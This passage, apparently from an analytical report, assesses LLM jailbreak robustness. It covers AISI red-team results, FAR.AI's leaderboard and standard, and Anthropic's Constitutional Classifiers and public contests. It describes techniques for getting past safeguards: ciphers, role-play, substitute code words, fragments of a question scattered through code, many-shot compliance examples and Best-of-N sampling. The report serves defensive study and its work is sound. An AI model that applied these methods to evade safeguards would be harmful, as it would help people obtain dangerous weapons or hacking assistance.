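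The attacks that came with a standard test had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Those figures did not indicate that rates above 95% were possible. On a selected group of tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, so the study is stronger evidence about how to test defences than about jailbreaks. Some attackers also had help that the public would not get, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers allowed a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that adds a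 month of work for every attacker would fail their test but still be worth having.

These rates also don't predict how well the next version of a defence will do. A developer can study the successful attacks and respond, as OpenAI did when it cut the success rate of its CyberGym jailbreak from 10% to zero. That zero needs the same caution as the study's published rates, though, because it applies to an attack OpenAI had already seen, and another attacker would try something else.

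### AISI's record

The best public data over time comes from AISI, whose experts have spent more than two years trying to break companies' safeguards. AISI usually measures how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested.

| System | Domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
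| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Hacking | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

The first two results are the most comparable, since both concern biology and the attacks worked about equally well. The testers could use a jailbreak that was already public on the earlier model but had to invent their own for the later one, which AISI estimated took about 40 times as much effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

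Davies concluded that some safeguards have improved a lot, although all remain vulnerable, and that the improvement comes mainly from companies' effort and investment. Davies also concluded that robustness varies greatly by subject, by company and by the kind of access an attacker has. For instance, the time needed to jailbreak the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company.

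If robustness depends mainly on companies' effort, forecasting it largely means forecasting what companies will choose to do. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before it released Fable 5, and nobody could have predicted that decision from trends in earlier test results. A company could just as easily move its safeguards staff to other work.

AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, in spring 2026, took only six hours, according to The Decoder. Extending the first two results would have meant another fortyfold rise within six months, from 7 hours to 280. The shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the GPT-5.5 test used requests about hacking rather than biology. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples but only 80.6% of the dangerous hacking ones. AISI had also warned readers not to treat its December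 report as a forecast.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's account. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. They found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that kept working through long hacking tasks and seemed to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to close each loophole before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

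In the same month, Timm and colleagues of FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attempts. Their attacks were fixed in advance, and they could not see inside the safeguards. OpenAI had also repaired the weaknesses that AISI reported before launch. Both results can therefore be right, but a graph combining them would show a sudden improvement that may not have happened.

Anthropic says that testers, including AISI, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before its launch. If the testers had similar access and the same standard of success as in the GPT-5.6 tests, Fable 5's safeguards would be far stronger than those of GPT-5.6, which was released a month later. Without those details, it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the safeguards.

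Attack success rates against today's models are poor evidence for either side of the dispute over jailbreaks. A developer may defend a dangerous model in 2028 much better than current ones, so a high rate now doesn't show that people will break that model just as often. If the rate is falling, better attackers could still reverse the trend, so the decline is poor evidence that the problem will go away without further work.

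### What past results can still predict

Past results can still be useful even if they don't let a developer predict whether the next attack success rate will be 3% or 6%. It may be enough to know which products are weakest, or roughly how much work an attacker will need.

Rankings might hold for longer than the rates. FAR.AI found a large gap between the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and that of jailbreaking the two strongest models, and a gap that large could remain after many changes to the requests or the judge. But a company's rank can still change with one release, as happened with the Grok and Llama models.

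A forecast can include the attacker's improvement, as the formula from Panfilov and colleagues does. But that formula leaves out how much work the target's developer will put into safeguards, which seems to matter more.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted how often the model would break its rules with ordinary users. It took conversations that people had held with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final answer for each. From these it predicted, for example, that answers breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. To check the method, it had GPT-5.5 write new answers in its own past conversations and compared the estimated failure rates with the real ones. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

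This check measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces a model already in use, not how well it predicts the next one's behavior. Its predictions about ordinary users may still be useful, because most people in those conversations were not reacting to the safeguards and would probably have sent much the same requests to the new model, whereas jailbreakers would have changed theirs.

### Measures that might forecast better

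The number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak is easier to interpret than a success rate per message. It combines the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the jailbreak's breadth in one figure, and it has no upper limit. On a graph, a rise from 10 hours to 100 is easy to see, while a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% looks small.

Failed attempts also provide some information when effort is measured in hours. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of finding none in *H* hours is *e^(−H/T)*, where *T* is the average time to find one. This chance is 5% when *T* is about *H ÷ 3*. So if a team finds nothing in 3,000 hours, one can be fairly confident that the average is at least 1,000 hours for people of similar skill. This lower bound is less convincing for a public contest, where a few experts may achieve more than a hundred beginners.

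Cost per universal jailbreak is easier to compare with a criminal's budget, and it also applies to automated attacks. But it needs frequent revision because models get cheaper to run and attackers share their tools. Most of the cost of a new attack may lie in inventing it, which later attackers don't have to pay for. In 2024, Best-of-N sampling with 100 attempts per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests.

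Repair time matters because a jailbreak is useful only until the developer fixes it. If attackers need ten days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the developer takes two days to fix it, attackers have a working jailbreak 2 days out of every 12, or 17% of the time. If better tools cut their search to two days, the figure rises to 50%. Repair time has to be measured from when the jailbreak first works, not from when the developer learns about it, because attackers may keep a good one secret for months.

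All three measures mix progress by defenders with progress by attackers. To separate them, testers could try both old and new attacks on both old and new safeguards. The entries in this invented example are the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's safeguards | 10 | 2 |
| This year's safeguards | 50 | 10 |

The safeguards became five times as hard to break with any given set of attacks, and the attacks became five times as fast, so a yearly report would show 10 hours both times and neither change would be visible. To fill in the top right corner, the developer has to keep its old safeguards running for testers after replacing them.

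The way to find out whether any of these measures can be projected is to publish predictions before the results exist. A developer or AISI could state in advance the domain, the testers' access, the definition of success and the limit on hours, and keep the harmful requests secret so that nobody can train on them. Forecasters would then give a probability, such as 70%, that the team will find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. A standard way to score this is

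*(forecast − result)²,*

where the result is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Over a few dozen combinations of model and domain, a useful trend should beat both that and the simple guess that the next model will do as well as the last one.

The method has to stay fixed until someone has checked the prediction against what happened. OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed its simulation so much before the next release that it could not fairly compare them with the actual results. It says it will prioritize such comparisons for future models.

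## Which present research carries over to dangerous models

The case for an early start depends on robustness research on harmless models still being useful when models become dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of this. In January 2025 its researchers described them as a way to reduce the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "once these risks become substantial". By May Anthropic was using them in a product.

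### Written rules and invented examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which content is permitted and which is forbidden. The rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests of every kind and answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the form of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. The researchers train two classifiers on the resulting data.

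The input classifier checks a request before the model answers it. After each word fragment of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off at fragment *k* if

*P(whole answer is harmful | first k fragments) > limit.*

The training examples are invented, so the developer doesn't have to wait for real people to ask about nerve gas. It can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples.

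### From prototype to product

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first contest, but the prototype that the contestants attacked refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial product. Nine of the contestants' 113 reports still answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because contestants had padded them to match more items on the marking scheme.

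The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The researchers did not run a human contest against this version, so the thousands of hours of failed attacks were on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

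A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Successful attackers used ciphers, role-play and harmless words in place of dangerous ones, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman.

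The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study them. Even so, the four successful participants each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its ASL-3 protections included Constitutional Classifiers. These were smaller than the classifiers that people had attacked in the contests and were required to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. When it replayed attacks that had worked against an early version, the prototype from the first contest blocked 93.1% and the system it planned to release blocked 98.3%, though old attacks are a weak test of a new safeguard.

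*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past classifiers that check requests and answers separately. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and tells the model to reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in riddles or code words, which look harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with the request.

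The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair, so they put a cheap first check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own internal activity. If *x* is the list of activity values, which the computer has already calculated, the probe's score is *w · x + b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, and the system then uses

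*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.*

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Computing cost, compared with the first | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
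| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. The jailbreak counts are too small to show much about robustness. Even if each attempt were equally likely to succeed against the first and last designs, there would be about a 15% chance that no more than one of the 14 jailbreaks found across the two would be of the last design. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts working outside the prize programme found some for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

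Anthropic tried the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Fable 5 came out six months later, and its classifiers are probably based on this system, since Anthropic worked on the method continuously and both systems check answers as the model writes them. This evidence doesn't show which parts Anthropic reused. The published systems covered weapons, so the classifiers for hacking must have needed at least new rules and new examples.

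OpenAI has arrived at a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI already used a low-compute topic filter to decide which conversations needed a check that takes more compute, and GPT-5.6 has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity.

Research on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic did not consider dangerous, became a working safeguard for later models within about four months. We would expect this if work on today's jailbreaks helps prepare for dangerous models. But it is only one success, chosen in hindsight, and the company that did the research also owned the product.

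### The jailbreak papers that added little

Many other projects produced less that carries over to dangerous models. When Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences, for example, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, thinks most papers presenting new attacks are no longer worth writing.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), published on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a major machine learning conference, compares the field to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed to label photographs slightly more accurately. The post favours accepting a jailbreak paper at a leading conference if it exposes a weakness in a model or defence that was supposed to be robust, or explores a new kind of threat, such as attacks on agents. It favours rejecting papers that offer another fictional scenario or encoding, because everybody knows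 that role-play and encodings can work. It also sees little value in reviving a patched attack with a small change. As evidence that such refinements don't matter, it points out that researchers still test models with GCG, an early program that searches for disruptive strings of characters, rather than with its slightly better successors.

Amazon's "fix this code" jailbreak would pass one part of this test because it exposed a gap in safeguards that people had attacked for thousands of hours. It would fail another because contestants in the first contest had already used its method, making a forbidden request sound harmless, against Anthropic's prototype. Anthropic could learn something about Fable 5 from it, but other researchers could learn little about jailbreaks in general.

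Rando records three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work, so reviewers should help decide what is worth doing.
- Even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough.
- AI systems are getting harder to break.

He largely agrees with the second reply but would rather see newcomers work on more promising problems. Constitutional Classifiers gives that reply some support, because Sharma and colleagues drew on published jailbreaks to test their classifiers. On the third, he accepts that products have improved but mostly credits closed systems with many components. He says that people have still broken all of them in some way, and that outsiders find it increasingly hard to study why.

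Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) develop this last complaint in *Position*, whose current subtitle is "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper compares jailbreaks with the older problem of fooling image classifiers. That problem remains unsolved, even though researchers could limit an attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, count wrong labels as successes, and have a program find strong attacks.

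Jailbreaks are hard to study rigorously because "harmful" has no formal definition, attackers can write anything, and people still find worse failures than automated attacks do. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as an automated judge scores them will get an almost perfect score, even if both miss the same dangerous answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may fail less often on average, but think developers have barely improved the worst case.

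At about the same time, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warned that the field risked "treading water". One of their examples is a check for faulty experiments that works less well on language models. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier, if only by replacing the picture, so if such an attack failed, researchers knew that something was wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no special defence, so a failed attack is much weaker evidence of a faulty test. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to work on smaller problems with clear measures, using models that anyone can examine.

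Anthropic followed half of this advice with Constitutional Classifiers. It chose a few subjects, a fixed list of questions and a marking scheme, which made progress measurable. But outsiders can't examine the classifiers, and the published account leaves out some details for security. Rando and colleagues consider whether layered products like this will make failures rare enough, but respond that complexity and secrecy can hide weaknesses from people who would otherwise find them. These criticisms weaken claims that a safeguard is secure more than claims that it is useful.

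### Missing science or unused engineering

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, deliberately sets a low bar. It covers the 67 techniques from the group's leaderboard. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found combination of these techniques from reliably getting usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard.

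*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says they could have met it without a scientific breakthrough, because other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and putting independent filters on requests and answers. They also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

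For these two models, the evidence mostly supports FAR.AI. The expert's attacks and the random ones worked best against the same models and subjects (a correlation of 0.93), so the companies could have found out where their safeguards were weakest with a cheap automated test. Still, a good classifier is hard to build from a published description, especially an incomplete one.

The standard doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which remain an unsolved research problem. Better engineering could bring the weakest products up to the level of the strongest, but nobody has shown how to make the strongest withstand a patient expert, as AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

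Developers also have no agreed method for comparing safeguards against biological misuse, or for deciding how much those safeguards should improve as models become more capable, according to the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

### Dual-use subjects and long tasks

Constitutional Classifiers first covered weapons, a subject that most customers never ask about. Anthropic thought this narrow focus would also reduce the number of people looking for jailbreaks, because few legitimate users would have a reason to bypass the classifiers. Hacking is different because programmers and security teams routinely make requests similar to those of attackers.

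Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 0.1% concern virology and 20% concern code. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block about 10 of them a day if it covered virology and about 2,000 if it covered code. To get from 2,000 to 10, the developer would have to make the classifier wrongly block 200 times fewer harmless requests, or let more attacks through.

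Broader rules seem to have increased refusals even in research limited to weapons. The 2025 method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when its rules covered all four kinds of weapon, compared with an extra 0.38% when they covered only chemical weapons. The two figures measure slightly different things. Cunningham and colleagues later reached 0.05% with rules for all four, so refusals of ordinary traffic can be reduced, but better training can't reveal whether a user has permission for a penetration test.

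Classifiers can still stop jailbreaks that seek help with hacking if the developer accepts that they will also block some honest programmers' requests, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin. Identity checks and separate access for vetted specialists are therefore likely to matter more for hacking than for biological weapons.

Agents cause a different problem, because the harm may come from a series of actions rather than any single answer, as in the Chinese espionage campaign. An exchange classifier has more context than an output classifier, but it can't connect tasks that an attacker spreads over several conversations or accounts. Monitoring a customer's whole history is more likely to connect such tasks.

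Frequent checks also interrupt more honest work. If a classifier wrongly stops 0.05% of steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 1,000 steps is

*1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39%.*

Mistakes would probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so some users would hardly notice them and others could barely work. A developer may need to let a doubtful task continue while a slower system reviews it, which is riskier when the agent can delete files or send messages during the review.

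The published tests provide little evidence on any of this. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with a fixed list of questions, and Timm and colleagues also looked only at chat answers. But in AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, some jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks.

### Sorting research by how long it is likely to last

Threat models, which describe who might misuse a system and what help they would need, can stay useful across many generations of AI. In 2025 Anthropic assumed that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need detailed answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI still concentrated on them in 2026. But the assumption needs regular checks, because Anthropic said its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, and an agent can do hours of work after one request. Writing assumptions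 down at least lets a developer see which ones have become false.

Methods for attacking and grading systems have also lasted. Sharma and colleagues had an unprotected model answer each question, listed the details in its answers, and scored jailbroken answers by how many of those details they included. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method a year later. Timm and colleagues, at a different organisation, adapted it and added separate checks that an answer was helpful and on topic, which should make padding less effective.

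Contests can also expose faults in parts of a product that no benchmark would cover. In Anthropic's first contest, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The error let users see up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic's researchers replaced their input and output classifiers within about a year, but they kept the principle of using several safeguards together. On a sample of prompts from the first contest, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one with it. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers did, because their mistakes overlapped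 less.

A fast repair process is useful whatever the next jailbreak looks like. For its ASL-3 report, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the contest by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained the classifier on those. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another one or two hours, although releasing it could take days. Because both halves came from the same contest, the test doesn't show how well the process would handle entirely new kinds of attack, some of which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months to fix.

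Individual prompts stop working much sooner. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The successful attacks on Anthropic's prototype did not include famous universal jailbreaks such as "God-Mode". The mechanisms behind individual prompts keep working for longer. In 2024, Anthropic described a technique that fills a conversation with invented examples of compliance, and FAR.AI was still using a version of it two years later. A paper that explains why a mechanism works is therefore likely to stay useful longer than one that lists a hundred prompts.

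Scores averaged over many kinds of harm are also unlikely to help much with later models. Schwinn and colleagues note that some robustness tests count copying copyrighted text as a failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. A score that includes such failures partly measures what the developer chose to forbid. Averages can hide large differences even within one subject. In Anthropic's first contest, only four reports answered the hardest question in enough detail to count, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If every request has equal weight, a developer can improve its average as much by refusing to reproduce song lyrics as by refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent.
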